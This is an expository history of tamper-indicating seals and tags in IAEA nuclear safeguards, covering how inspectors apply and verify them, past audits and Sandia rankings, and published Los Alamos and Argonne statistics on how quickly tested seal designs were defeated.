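# Lessons from the defeat of tamper-indicating seals and tags in nuclear safeguards

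## What seals and tags do in nuclear safeguards

A tamper-indicating seal is a device that leaves evidence when someone opens the thing it closes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, fastens seals to containers of uranium and plutonium, to doors and hatches, to reactor equipment, and to its own cameras and instruments. A tag is a mark or device that uniquely identifies an item, so that inspectors can detect a substitute. Both are part of nuclear safeguards, the measures the IAEA uses to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, as most states have promised to do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The IAEA relies heavily on seals, many of which are no bigger than a coin and cost a few dollars to make. But from the 1990s, American laboratory teams showed that they could defeat the seals they examined, including some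 safeguards seals, quickly and with ordinary tools.

### The inspector's problem

Inspectors can measure how much plutonium a container holds, but measuring takes time, exposes people to radiation and interrupts the plant. Some material also soon becomes hard to reach. Spent fuel in dry storage, for example, may be practically inaccessible for decades. Inspectors therefore measure once, and afterwards they need reason to believe that nothing has changed.

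IAEA inspectors cannot stay at a facility to watch its nuclear material. The agency regularly sends a core group of about 275 inspectors into the field to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2024 it carried out a little over 3,000 verification activities at those places, an average of two or three for each. For the rest of the year the material sits in a building that belongs to the host state, the party being inspected, among that state's staff and usually in containers that the facility chose. Sandia National Laboratories' training course *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) asks, "How do you verify a container you don't own?" A thief might have a few minutes with a sealed truck at a rest stop, but a host state that wanted to cheat would have the container to itself for months, with workshops and specialists at hand.

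Between visits, inspectors try to preserve continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that an item has not changed since someone last verified it. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge*, by Bean, Blair and Pickett, describes it as a level of confidence that rises and falls. Confidence is highest just after a measurement, then declines as doubts accumulate about whether someone has moved the item or a camera has failed. A new check raises it, an equipment failure lowers it suddenly, and below some level the inspectors have to measure everything again. How often they should check depends on how fast a state could cheat. Bean and colleagues reason that if a state would need twelve months to divert enough fresh reactor fuel for a weapon, checking at least every six months should catch it.

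*A Global Perspective on Continuity of Knowledge*, Blair and Rowe's summary of a 2014 expert panel, notes that it is easy to tell when inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge and hard to establish that they have kept it. A seal provides no evidence if inspectors cannot reach it, and Iran has let none into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that four Western governments told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of Iran's uranium stockpile for a year and a half. The EU pointed out that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities.

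### Seals, locks and tags

The basic method of safeguards is accountancy, which means checking the state's books against measurements. Containment and surveillance supplement it. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines containment as the structural features (walls, lids, casks) that keep anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected, and surveillance as observation by an inspector or by a recording device such as a camera. Containment is weakest at a container's opening, so the seal goes there. It joins the movable parts, for instance a lid and a rim, so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the container.

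*Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014), a presentation for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, stresses that seals are not locks. Unlike a lock, a seal does not resist or delay entry, and cutters will remove most seals in a second. Johnston, who worked on the seal-testing team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, adds in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005) that some products combine the two functions but are neither the best lock nor the best seal.

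Defeating a seal means gaining access to what it protects without leaving evidence that the seal's inspection procedure would find, so cutting the seal off is not enough. In the usual case, as Johnston describes it, the attacker removes the seal and then puts it back or replaces it with a counterfeit, undetected. Whether a seal has been defeated therefore depends on the procedure. The same seal might be defeated if an inspector only glances at it, but not if a technician examines it under a microscope.

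An episode in Iran shows the difference between destroying a seal and defeating it. In August 2005, workers at a uranium-conversion plant in Isfahan cut the IAEA's seals from their equipment after Iran told the agency that it intended to restart the plant. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, by the anthropologist Weichselbraun, describes the emergency meeting of the agency's board that followed within days and the finding of noncompliance in September. The workers had not defeated the seals, because everyone knew that the plant was open.

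A tag identifies an item but, unlike a seal, does not show whether anyone has been inside it. Some tags are serial numbers. Others use random patterns that are hard to copy. The reflective particle tag, for example, is a patch of acrylic with mineral flakes scattered through it, and an inspector can compare its speckle pattern with an earlier image. Johnston warns against relying on tags for more than identification. Bar codes and radio-frequency labels are convenient for inventory, but they are rarely of much use for detecting tampering because an adversary can generally lift them off and reapply them, or counterfeit them. A seal needs a built-in tag, because even a perfect seal would be useless if anyone could replace it with an identical one.

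Seals are either passive or active. A passive seal has no monitoring electronics, and inspectors use it once. An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors a loop, often of optical fibre, and logs each opening and closing. Around 2006, by Sandia's figures, the agency deployed some 30,000 passive seals and 2,000 active ones each year. It used more passive seals because they cost less. Materials for a simple metal seal cost about a dollar, while an electronic seal can cost a few thousand, according to a report in Nuclear Engineering International. Active seals also need readers and upkeep, but they can record when they were opened and in some cases report it remotely. Evidence that a passive seal was opened has to survive until someone inspects the seal, and finding it may take forensic work.

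### The life of one metal cup seal

The agency has used the metal cup seal more than any other passive seal. It has a brass base and a copper cap and is about three-quarters of an inch across. It has been in service since the 1960s, and a successor that inspectors can check on the spot is now replacing it. Weichselbraun, who did fieldwork at the agency as an intern in its safeguards training section, followed the metal cup seal from manufacture to dissection.

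A factory in the United States stamps the cap of each seal with the letters IAEA and a six-digit serial number. Since a stamped number is easy to copy, technicians at a laboratory near Vienna drip molten solder into the cap and scratch it with a metal tool as it hardens. At headquarters, other technicians photograph both sides of the cap and the base and file the images with the serial number, the date and the batch. They receive 500 seals a week, and entering them usually takes three days. The agency can later compare a seal with its photographs, but how much a match proves depends on the assumptions that nobody can reproduce the scratches and that nobody has altered the pictures. Agency staff regard the scratches as unique because they are made by hand.

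At the facility, an inspector passes a wire around the door handle or through the hasp, feeds the ends through two holes in the seal's base, and ties them. Three square knots are recommended, but an inspector whom Weichselbraun calls Elizabeth prefers four, and knows that with six the cap may not close. Trainers pay close attention to knots because headquarters examines them, and a sloppy one has its own error code. The job is easy in the training room but harder in a nuclear plant, where inspectors thread the wire in gloves while sweating under a hard hat.

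A small metal seal can provide evidence about whether a door has been opened, but only if its wire loop holds the door shut and the rest of the container is sound. The IAEA's 2011 manual *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* therefore requires inspectors to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal. Sandia's course describes container verification as a complex issue "still lacking sufficient attention".

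Elizabeth then snaps the cap over the base, hiding the knot and the solder, spins it to check that it sits properly, and writes the serial number and location on a form. The agency now has a record that links one set of scratches to one door. The record doesn't show what is behind the door, so the agency relies on an earlier measurement for that. If that measurement was wrong, the error persists for as long as the agency relies on the seal.

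The seal may stay in place for up to three years, depending on conditions, and it sends no signal. One inspector called it a "sleeping inspector", after "sleeping policeman", a European term for a speed bump. Its presence probably discourages casual meddling.

On the return visit, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire, and takes the whole seal assembly back to Vienna. The inspector can spot a missing seal, a severed wire or a wrong serial number on site, but not a good counterfeit, because the marks that would expose it are inside the closed cap. After fitting a new seal, the inspector leaves without knowing whether the old one was genuine.

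At headquarters, technicians decontaminate the seal, cut it open with what Weichselbraun calls an "expensive can opener", photograph the solder, and compare the new picture with the one on file. A match is good evidence that the cap is the one the agency sent out. The technicians then judge from the knot, the wire and the look of the metal whether anyone opened the seal in the meantime. Heidi Smartt, a Sandia researcher who works on replacement seals, told Nuclear Engineering International that this part of the examination is "relatively subjective", with staff feeling the seal and studying it for anything that worries them. The examination cannot show when a seal was opened. All this labour explains why a seal with three dollars' worth of metal in it costs the agency up to forty. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* puts the number of passive seals the agency verified in 2021 at over 17,000,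 and the IAEA's count for seals of every type that year is 27,900.

### False alarms and missed openings

A seal check is a yes-or-no test for evidence of tampering, and it can miss tampering or raise a false alarm.

A false alarm occurs when a seal looks suspect although nobody has tried to cheat. A work crew may have hit it with equipment, or the inspector may have tied it badly. Technicians who can no longer trust a seal return it as "unverified", and then, as one inspector told Weichselbraun, "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story". The agency's response depends on what the seal was guarding. For a box of inspection equipment left overnight, resetting the equipment may be enough. For a large quantity of nuclear material, inspectors review the camera footage, question the operator, and if necessary hurry back to recount everything the seal had covered. According to the IAEA's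 glossary, such an anomaly does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and verifying the material itself settles the question. False alarms take money and patience to resolve, but the agency knows about them and can correct them. Their worse effect is that frequent innocent breakages would make a deliberate one harder to notice.

A missed opening is the reverse: someone has defeated the seal, but headquarters passes it, so no one knows to respond. Elizabeth told Weichselbraun that inspection results are satisfactory 99.9 percent of the time. That figure is reassuring only to someone who already trusts the test, since every successful defeat would be counted as satisfactory. The agency's technicians considered the metal seal robust, reasoning that no one had yet defeated it. Weichselbraun contrasts this with Johnston's earlier remark that defeated seals are by definition never detected.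 That remark is a little too strong, since a camera or a new measurement might still expose the theft even though the seal check would not.

The agency's own sampling formula makes it possible to put rough numbers on the danger. Suppose a store holds N containers and a cheat must open D of them to get enough material. To have a probability of 1 − β of picking at least one of the opened containers, inspectors must check

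n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

containers, rounded up. With 100 containers, five of them opened, and a target of 90 percent, n comes to 37. The calculation assumes that checking an opened container always reveals the tampering, and the glossary concedes that planners often do assume a zero mistake rate for yes-or-no tests. Now let the seal check catch a defeated seal only half the time. The chance of detection drops from 90 percent to about 64. If the cheat has a method that the check cannot catch at all, the chance is zero, and inspecting all 100 seals would not raise it.

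### Attestation

Some computer chips can produce a comparable kind of evidence, known as attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip starts up, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the software that it loads. A distant verifier sends it a random number, and the chip uses the secret key to sign a statement containing that number, its own identity and the fingerprint. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the random number is the one just sent, which rules out an old reply, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. Like a seal, the chip sits on the premises of the party under inspection, and the verifier must rely on the evidence it provides. The secret key, like the solder marks, identifies one device and is supposed to be impossible to copy, while the fingerprint,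 like the wire, is meant to reveal a change. The IAEA already uses an electronic seal that combines the two technologies. It holds secret keys for authenticating its data and erases them if it detects that someone has opened its housing. Both technologies are vulnerable to forgery, since anyone who extracts the key from a chip can sign false statements that the verifier will accept, just as a perfect copy of a metal cup seal would pass inspection in Vienna.

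## 1960s to 1993: how seals and tags came into use

### An American seal in Vienna

Sastre, who worked at Brookhaven, an American nuclear laboratory, cited ancient Egyptian seals as a precedent in *The Use of Seals as a Safeguards Tool* (1969). Egyptian cabinets had no conventional locks, but the owner could tie a string between knobs on the lid and sides and protect both ends with a clay seal. In Tutankhamun's tomb, graffiti near the doors record when inspectors found the seals intact. The metal cup seal of the 1960s worked in much the same way, using wire instead of string and metal instead of clay.

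The IAEA's board approved its first safeguards system in 1961, for small reactors only. The agency's inspectors made their first visit a year later, to a research reactor in Norway, according to the booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983). By 1968 the board had extended the system to larger reactors and to plants that make or reprocess fuel.

Americans developed the metal cup seal for their own nuclear material before the IAEA adopted it. A paper published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, cites the seal as domestic technology that the agency took over with little or no modification. Staff at the American national laboratories maintained that the agency adopted such seals only after they had been modified, but according to the paper, anyone who examines the customised seals will find the changes very minor.

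The dispute matters because an American plant mainly had to worry about a thief or a dishonest employee, who would have to evade guards and colleagues, while the IAEA had to worry about the state that employed the guards. But the IAEA's procedure was stricter. In routine American uranium shipments, according to the Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1993), the receiver checked that the seal was intact and that its stamped number matched the one the shipper had reported. The IAEA also recorded the random marks inside each seal's cap and compared them after use. The nearly unchanged seal may therefore have protected the IAEA better than it protected an American shipper.

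The IAEA also needed seals to meet its own deadlines. The agency estimated that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, and it aimed to detect a loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks. It could not do that with complete inventories alone. A complete inventory requires shutting down the process and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes longer than ten days, and most plant operators would not consider more than one or two a year. Between inventories, the agency had to rely on seals and cameras, at least for material that was not moving through the plant.

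### The 1984 audit

In 1982 a congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adequate equipment. GAO's *New And Better Equipment Being Made Available For International Nuclear Safeguards* (1984) reports that the IAEA applied and then verified more than 6,000 seals in 1982. Inspectors made almost 1,700 inspections that year, so the average was three or four seals per inspection.

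An American aid programme, which began in 1976, had developed three seals for the agency. The improved type-E seal was the metal cup seal with a double cap, meant to make tampering harder. It cost about two dollars, and the agency had bought 25,000. The type-X seal, which cost six dollars, was a stainless-steel cup held together by spring fingers, with lines scribed on the inside as its signature. GAO describes it as the most durable and tamper-resistant of the non-electronic designs tested, but gives neither the tests nor their results. GAO also describes the seal as in use in the main text of the audit but lists it only as available in the equipment table, so it is unclear whether inspectors were using it.

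Inspectors could not check the integrity of either seal on site, which conflicted with the aim of detecting missing plutonium within two or three weeks.

The third design, an electronic seal, would have removed the delay. It sent pulses of light around a fibre-optic loop and displayed a three-digit number that kept changing, in a random series that the makers had programmed into that one seal. Breaking the loop stopped the series, so an inspector who knew the series could compare the displayed number with the one due at that moment. The programme supplied ten of these seals, then ended development because the finished product would have cost more than the agency could pay.

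On the subcommittee's main question, GAO found that neither the United States nor the IAEA had criteria for "adequate" equipment. American officials drew up a plan of how each device should operate and tested the device against it. They also gave GAO a list of qualities to consider: reliability, ease of maintenance, ease of operation, cost, portability, how much the device intruded on the plant, and whether IAEA staff liked and trusted it. The questions under these headings cover false alarms and repair needs, but not how hard it would be for a state to defeat the device.

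GAO had no standard for judging the programme and no authority to audit the IAEA itself, so it looked at whether the agency used the equipment it received. By that measure the programme had done well, with 15 of its 21 types of equipment in use or available. Acceptance by users is a reasonable test of a measuring instrument or a film scanner, because users notice its faults. Inspectors abandoned one scanner that, according to a man who otherwise liked it, was noisy enough to "drive you from the room". But acceptance is a poor test of a seal, because users do not notice when it is successfully defeated.

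New equipment also needed the consent of the people being inspected. Operators worried that a faulty device would raise false alarms, which would embarrass them politically and take time to resolve. GAO reports that they wanted the agency to have proven instruments but did not want them tested in their own plants. These concerns favoured simple devices that operators already knew.

### RECOVER

A camera that breaks down the day after an inspector leaves may record nothing until the next visit. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began a project called RECOVER (Remote Continual Verification) to catch such failures early and so make better use of a small inspectorate.

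A monitoring unit attached to each surveillance or containment device would detect faults and report them to a collecting unit elsewhere in the facility. A central unit in Vienna would telephone the collecting units around the world, retrieve their stored data, and flash an alert on a screen. The agency could then decide how to respond. An inspector on site could get the same data with a portable reader.

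In November 1980 the IAEA and six member countries, from both sides of the Cold War, joined the United States in an international test of RECOVER, and testing continued through 1982. The project cost about $4.1 million. An IAEA official told GAO that RECOVER never reached the stage of development the agency required, and American and IAEA officials had generally not thought it urgent. The United States gave up on an international system reporting to Vienna and turned to local and regional monitoring. RECOVER would have done little for the metal cup seal anyway, because that seal has no status to transmit.

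### An unmeasured contribution

Official assessments of the period were fairly open about how hard it was to quantify the value of seals. The IAEA's targets for material accountancy were a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion and less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, but it had no such targets for seals and cameras. It conceded in its 1983 booklet that there was "no satisfactory method" for quantifying the detection probability that seals and cameras added. It therefore had no way to calculate an overall probability at plants that combined them with material accountancy, as most did. It also said that no system could detect diversion with complete certainty.

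This was awkward because the agency was relying on containment and surveillance to make up for the weaknesses of accountancy. Measurements in plants handling nuclear material in bulk were uncertain by around 1 percent. For a plant handling a tonne of plutonium, that is about ten kilograms, more than the eight kilograms the agency considered enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The booklet called for better measurement and for effective containment and surveillance to offset this uncertainty, but nobody could tell how much they offset it.

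A decade later, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, still found the contribution of containment and surveillance "very difficult to quantify". The mid-1990s report argued that judging safeguards only by the precision of measurements would underestimate them, because containment and surveillance rule out some ways of diverting material and make others less likely.

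OTA also pointed out that seals, however good, protect only what inspectors know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. OTA judged that making sure there were no undeclared facilities was probably more important than making small improvements at declared ones. But it warned that if safeguards at declared sites deteriorated, diverting material from them would become more attractive.

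### Random signatures

From the late 1970s, designers looked for signatures that were as random as the solder marks in a metal cup seal but that inspectors could read in the field.

Ultrasonic seals have their signature inside the seal. A reader sends in pulses of high-frequency sound and records the echoes, which depend on how the internal parts are randomly arranged. In a Canadian design, the random feature was a coil of wire. Sound travels well through water, so ultrasonic seals suited spent fuel in cooling ponds. Blair (2012), in *Sandia Safeguards Overview*, describes a Sandia reader from the late 1970s that could handle several ultrasonic designs, including the Canadian one, a British seal for fuel containers and one from the European Community's research centre. Canada and the United States had divided the work on seals for Canadian-designed reactors, with Canada making the seal and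 Sandia the reader.

Sandia developed the COBRA seal in the 1980s. The installer passes a bundle of optical fibres through the hasp or bolt and brings both ends into a clear plastic body. Closing the body cuts some of the fibres at random, so light sent through the loop produces a pattern of bright and dark points on the face of the seal. The inspector photographs the pattern at once and compares that photograph with one taken on the next visit. Unlike the metal cup seal, a COBRA seal gets its signature during installation and stays in place while inspectors check it.

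Reflective particle tags came from arms control. In the 1980s American and Soviet negotiators were working on START, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, and tags offered a way to enforce a numerical limit without counting a whole arsenal at once. If each permitted missile carried one tag, a single missile without a tag would prove a violation. But the inspected country would keep the tags for years and would have the most reason to copy them. To prevent copying, Sandia's designers relied on the tag's thickness, which lets its mineral flakes lie at different depths and angles. Different flakes glint as the light moves, so a flat picture of the tag will not pass for the tag itself.

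A presentation published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials puts the programme's cost at $30 million over six years. It lists the programme's assumptions, including a very sophisticated cheater with an unlimited budget and no inspectors continuously present. Tolk, in *Reflective particle technology for identification of critical components*, stated that the tags were designed to resist copying and transfer even after years under the control of a very determined adversary. This claim came from the laboratory that designed the tags, and arms control inspectors never tested it. Negotiators gave up the high-technology tags in the final bargaining. Under the treaty that the two countries signed in July 1991, each supplied and applied its own unique identifiers, which the other side's inspectors had the right to read.

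Designers used the particle tags in seals instead. Sandia's Python seal combined a fibre-optic pattern like COBRA's with a particle tag, and another design embedded the ends of its loop in epoxy full of reflective particles. In June 1993 the Department of Energy demonstrated both seals, along with COBRA and the old metal cup seal, at a uranium plant in Ohio on containers that might carry uranium from dismantled Russian warheads.

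An unrepeatable signature, such as a random pattern, protects a seal only against counterfeiting. In the department's account of the demonstration, Sokkappa of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sorted attacks on seals into counterfeiting the seal, removing and reapplying it, and bypassing it by entering the container somewhere else. An inspector would still find the genuine pattern if a cheat managed to reapply the original seal or went in through a hole in the bottom of the drum. Sokkappa wanted evaluators to specify the attackers' skill and equipment, then estimate how long an attack would take, what it would cost, and how likely inspectors were to notice. None of this was on the list of qualities that officials had given GAO ten years earlier.

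### Sandia's evaluation of 1993

Meanwhile, the Department of Energy had become concerned about the seals at its own nuclear sites and asked Sandia to evaluate them. In *Tamper-Indicating Devices and Safeguards Seals Evaluation Test Report*, Horton and Waddoups (1993) began with a questionnaire and found eleven types of seal at 18 facilities, most of which used the metal cup seal. They chose to test loop seals from four manufacturers and adhesive labels from seven. The labels were made of paper, vinyl or a tough polyester film called mylar.

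Most of the published work concerned wear and tear. The testers heated, chilled and dampened the labels, then peeled them, pulled them sideways, soaked them in solvents and rubbed them with sandpaper. They hung loop seals from a hasp with a 50-pound load for a minute, and dropped a five-pound weight one foot on the end of a cord. They also attached the seals to an 87-pound drum and dropped it 30 inches onto concrete. The metal cup seal survived, but the thinner of the wires that sites used with it snapped in the drop and pull tests.

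For each test the authors ranked the seals, with 1 as the best, and then added up the ranks.

| Seal | Ranks for handling and durability | Rank for tamper resistance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mylar label | 1 throughout | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Vinyl label | 2 or 3 | 1 of 3 | 18 |
| Paper label | 2 or 3 | 2 of 3 | 20 |
| Cable lock | 1 throughout | 1 of 4 | 6 |
| Padlock seal | 2, but 4 for humidity | 3 of 4 | 15 |
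| Metal cup seal | 3, but 2 for humidity | 2 of 4 | 16 |
| Folded metal seal | 4, but 3 for humidity | 4 of 4 | 23 |

These totals are a strange way to choose a seal, because they count resistance to tampering, a seal's main purpose, as only one of six or eight qualities. The mylar label comes first overall even though it was the worst of the labels at resisting tampering, and the padlock narrowly beats the metal cup seal even though it was easier to tamper with. Some of the ranks also did not come from tests. The cable lock and the padlock skipped the drop and pull tests because the authors were confident that both would have beaten the other two loop seals. The ranks also show only how the seals compare with each other, so one of the four loop seals would come first even if an expert could defeat them all in minutes.

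A more durable label can also be worse at showing tampering. Solvents loosened the paper and vinyl labels but left them wrinkled or falling apart, which would show an inspector that someone had tampered with them. Mylar held up much better, and Horton and Waddoups attributed its vulnerability to tampering to that durability. They still made a mylar label their first choice. For the future, they suggested a label containing tiny capsules of dye that would burst if someone tampered with it. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this, and they expected that an accidental bump might also burst the capsules.

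The rankings for tamper resistance were based mainly on separate vulnerability tests, which the authors considered too sensitive to include in the published volume. Readers therefore could not learn who had attacked the seals, with what equipment, or how long it took. The authors recommended the cable lock, which cost 59 cents, partly because it "requires specialized tampering to defeat it". This wording suggests that the testers knew of a way to defeat it. Where the cable was too thick for the container, they recommended the metal cup seal.

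They did report that none of the three kinds of label was "defeatable under the constraints of a two-man-rule environment". At the department's sites, sealed containers generally sat in vaults that nobody could enter alone, and the two people inside had to watch each other. An attacker would have had to tamper with a seal in front of the second person or recruit them. The IAEA could not rely on this protection, because both people in a host state's store would be working for the state under inspection.

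## 1992 to 2008: the Los Alamos and Argonne seal tests

### The testers

In 1992, a year before Sandia published its rankings, the physicist Roger Johnston took charge of the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In a vulnerability assessment, testers look for ways an adversary could defeat a device, and then for ways to make it harder to defeat. Unlike Sandia, which had withheld the details of its vulnerability tests, Johnston's team published statistics on its attacks.

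Getting into a sealed container without leaving traces is partly a craft, and the team's membership reflected that. By 2005, according to Johnston, the team included physicists, mechanical technicians, an industrial psychologist, an artist, a former car-body repairman and students with security clearances. They began each assessment by asking junior staff how people really used the seal, because managers and manufacturers often had an unrealistic picture. Then they handled the seal and brainstormed attacks. Nobody could criticise an idea at this stage, however silly, because silly ideas sometimes led to practical ones. Afterwards they picked out the promising attacks, developed them far enough to judge whether they would work, and devised countermeasures.

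Johnston's procedure had four more steps: perfecting the attacks, demonstrating them, testing them rigorously, and testing the countermeasures. Sponsors rarely paid for these. The steps were slow, expensive and hard to make realistic, and they made security managers uncomfortable by showing the weaknesses vividly.

Government agencies and private companies funded the work. Johnston and Garcia complain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2002) that sponsors often supplied only one sample of a seal and wanted it back undamaged, when a good assessment needs dozens or hundreds. The seals that sponsors supplied are not a random sample of the market, which Johnston put at more than 5,000 types. The team's percentages therefore describe the seals it studied and may not hold for others.

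### The first 94 designs

The first published results covered 79 passive seals. Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995) reported in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* that they had learned how to defeat every one. Some of the seals were in use, or under consideration, for nuclear security, arms control or nuclear materials accounting.

By 1996 the count had reached 94. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia list 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables, 13 plastic seals, ten metal ribbons, ten bolts, eight wire loops, two secure containers, two passive fibre-optic seals and three electronic seals. The electronic seals were active designs and the other 91 were passive. Most of the 94 were in widespread use in industry and the American government. The three categories closest to the IAEA's main seals (wire loops, fibre-optic seals and electronic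 seals) account for only 13 of them, and Johnston and Garcia do not say how many of these the agency used.

The team defeated all 94 seals. It demonstrated one to three different defeats for each, 132 in total, and devised further attacks on most of the seals that it did not fully demonstrate.

All 132 defeats were "low-tech", a term Johnston and Garcia defined broadly. The tools and supplies had to be fairly cheap and available to the public, at least in small quantities. But the attacker could use a home or commercial machine shop, and any help that the seal's manufacturer or users would give to anyone who asked. Some defeats took considerable practice or the manual skill of an average artisan, but many did not. One person could easily carry everything needed, and in some cases could hide it in a trouser pocket.

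One well-practised person working alone took 4.3 minutes on average to defeat a seal, with a range from 3 seconds to 125 minutes. A few slow defeats raised the average above the typical time. Without the 125-minute defeat, the mean of the other 131 would be about 3.4 minutes. The equipment, supplies and machining for a first attack cost 56 dollars on average, with a range from 15 cents to 750 dollars. A second attack on the same kind of seal cost much less because the attacker could reuse most of the equipment.

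### Price and defeat time

The researchers found almost no relationship between a seal's price and how hard it was to defeat. They had expected expensive seals to be the hardest, according to *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997), the Los Alamos National Laboratory press release that announced the results.

They used Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.08 between the price of a seal, bought a thousand at a time, and the time needed to defeat it. The square of r, 0.0064, is the share of the variation in defeat time that a straight line based on price accounts for, which is less than 1 percent. Even if price and defeat time were unrelated, a sample of 132 defeats would show a correlation at least this strong about a third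 of the time.

The slope of the fitted line was also small. Each extra dollar in the price of a seal added, on average, less than a second to the time needed to defeat it. Among seals that cost less than a dollar, the more expensive ones did no better than the cheaper ones. Price was slightly more strongly correlated with the cost of an attack, at 0.31, and each extra dollar in the price of a seal added about 50 cents to that cost. Johnston and Garcia dismissed the effect as too small to matter, and in practical terms it was, although it is unlikely to be due to chance.

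The result is good evidence against choosing a seal by its price. It is weaker evidence about electronic seals, since the sample included only three. In a larger sample, published ten years later, prices differed by a factor of 10,000, but the correlation between price and defeat time was still only 0.10. The line fitted to that sample showed defeat time rising by 0.3 seconds per dollar. At that rate, an electronic seal costing an extra thousand dollars would take about five minutes longer to defeat, which would make little difference to a host state.

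### From 94 designs to 244

The team kept adding seals, and every new one fell too.

| Year of publication | Designs defeated | Attacks demonstrated | Mean time | What the mean covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 94 | 132 | 4.3 minutes | every attack |
| 2002 | 198 | 289 | not given in the 2002 paper | – |
| 2006 | 244 | 393 | 1.4 minutes | only the fastest attack on each seal |

The later mean counts only the quickest attack on each design, so it would be lower even if nothing else had changed. The fall from 4.3 to 1.4 minutes therefore does not show that seals got worse or that the testers got faster.

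*New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) gives a median time of 43 seconds for these fastest attacks. Tools and supplies for the first attack cost an average of 78 dollars and a median of 5 dollars. Repeating the attack on another seal of the same design cost an average of 62 cents and a median of 9 cents. A weakness that, once found, works against every unit of a design is called a class break, and these repeat costs show how cheap it can be to exploit one.

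The team also recorded how long it took to think of each attack. The mean was 2.3 hours and the median 12 minutes. Johnston and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks were fairly obvious, but the team had by then studied seals for some 15 years. Learning to carry out an attack well often took much longer than thinking of it, and the published summaries give no figure for practice. The headline attack times exclude both practice and preparation. In *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, the notes to a talk for American and Russian seal specialists in Moscow, Johnston (2006) defined attack time as the time spent at the container.

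Johnston (2006) reports in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, an *American Scientist* article, that the fastest attack on each seal took about half an hour at most, and less than two minutes for most seals. The team had by then catalogued at least 105 general ways to attack a seal. In some, the attacker opens the seal without damaging it, hides the damage or makes a convincing counterfeit. Others exploit weaknesses in the factory or the post before anyone installs the seal, in the electronic reader, in the inspection records or in the habits of the staff.

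Johnston and colleagues judged that 60 percent of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, which more often involved changing how people installed or inspected the seal than changing the seal itself. They judged that another 27 percent had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more costly, which left about one attack in eight without a practical countermeasure. These percentages probably rest mainly on the team's judgement, since sponsors rarely funded tests of the countermeasures.

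By February 2008 Johnston was running the same kind of work at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. An Argonne web page from that month, *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, repeats the figures for the 244 designs, as does Johnston and Warner's 2010 talk, *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*. The statistics that circulated under Argonne's name were therefore the 2006 Los Alamos results.

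### What counted as success

Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, explains that the team counted an attack as a success if it reliably escaped detection under the procedure that inspectors used in the field. If the team had no particular user in mind, it followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure. If the manufacturer had none, the team made up a procedure it considered typical.

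Johnston also published the evidence behind the 393 successes, which is more than most testers do and makes the headline figures easier to weigh.

| Basis for counting the attack as a success | Share of the 393 attacks |
|---|---|
| Rigorous blind or double-blind test on the seal's actual users or inspectors | 7% |
| Users or inspectors examined attacked seals in a less formal test and missed the attack | 7% |
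| Users or inspectors watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work | 22% |
| A briefing convinced the users | 30% |
| The team's own experience, with no user or application to test against | 34% |

Only about 28 attacks had passed a rigorous test, while about 134 counted as successes on the team's word alone. The middle rows provide some evidence, because security managers had little to gain from conceding that their seals could be defeated. But a manager's agreement that an attack would work does not show that an inspector would miss it. The table also counts attacks rather than seals, so it does not show how many of the 244 designs had failed at least one blind test.

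Johnston and Garcia observed in 2002 that managers tended to send their best inspectors to rigorous tests, and that these inspectors knew they were being tested and often did not follow their normal routine. Such inspectors miss fewer attacks than they would on an ordinary day, but they also raise more false alarms. An experiment with copies of ancient clay seals shows this tendency to raise false alarms. Johnston's team asked volunteers to pick out counterfeit impressions and told them that these were a small minority. The volunteers still called far too many impressions fake, and on average they were wrong nearly a third of the time.

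Expertise did not necessarily help people detect tampering. At a 2006 conference on seals in Santa Barbara, the team showed about 70 specialists in tamper detection a set of food and medicine packages, some of which an undergraduate had quickly tampered with using readily available tools. The specialists did no better than chance at identifying those packages. The test used consumer packaging, which has to be very cheap, and the specialists were not using the procedures of a nuclear inspectorate. But the result suggests that general knowledge of tampering is no substitute for knowing what a particular attack looks like.

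To record how thorough an inspection each attack could survive, the team sorted defeats into four types:

- Type 1 fools an inspector who follows the usual or recommended procedure.
- Type 2 fools an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal.
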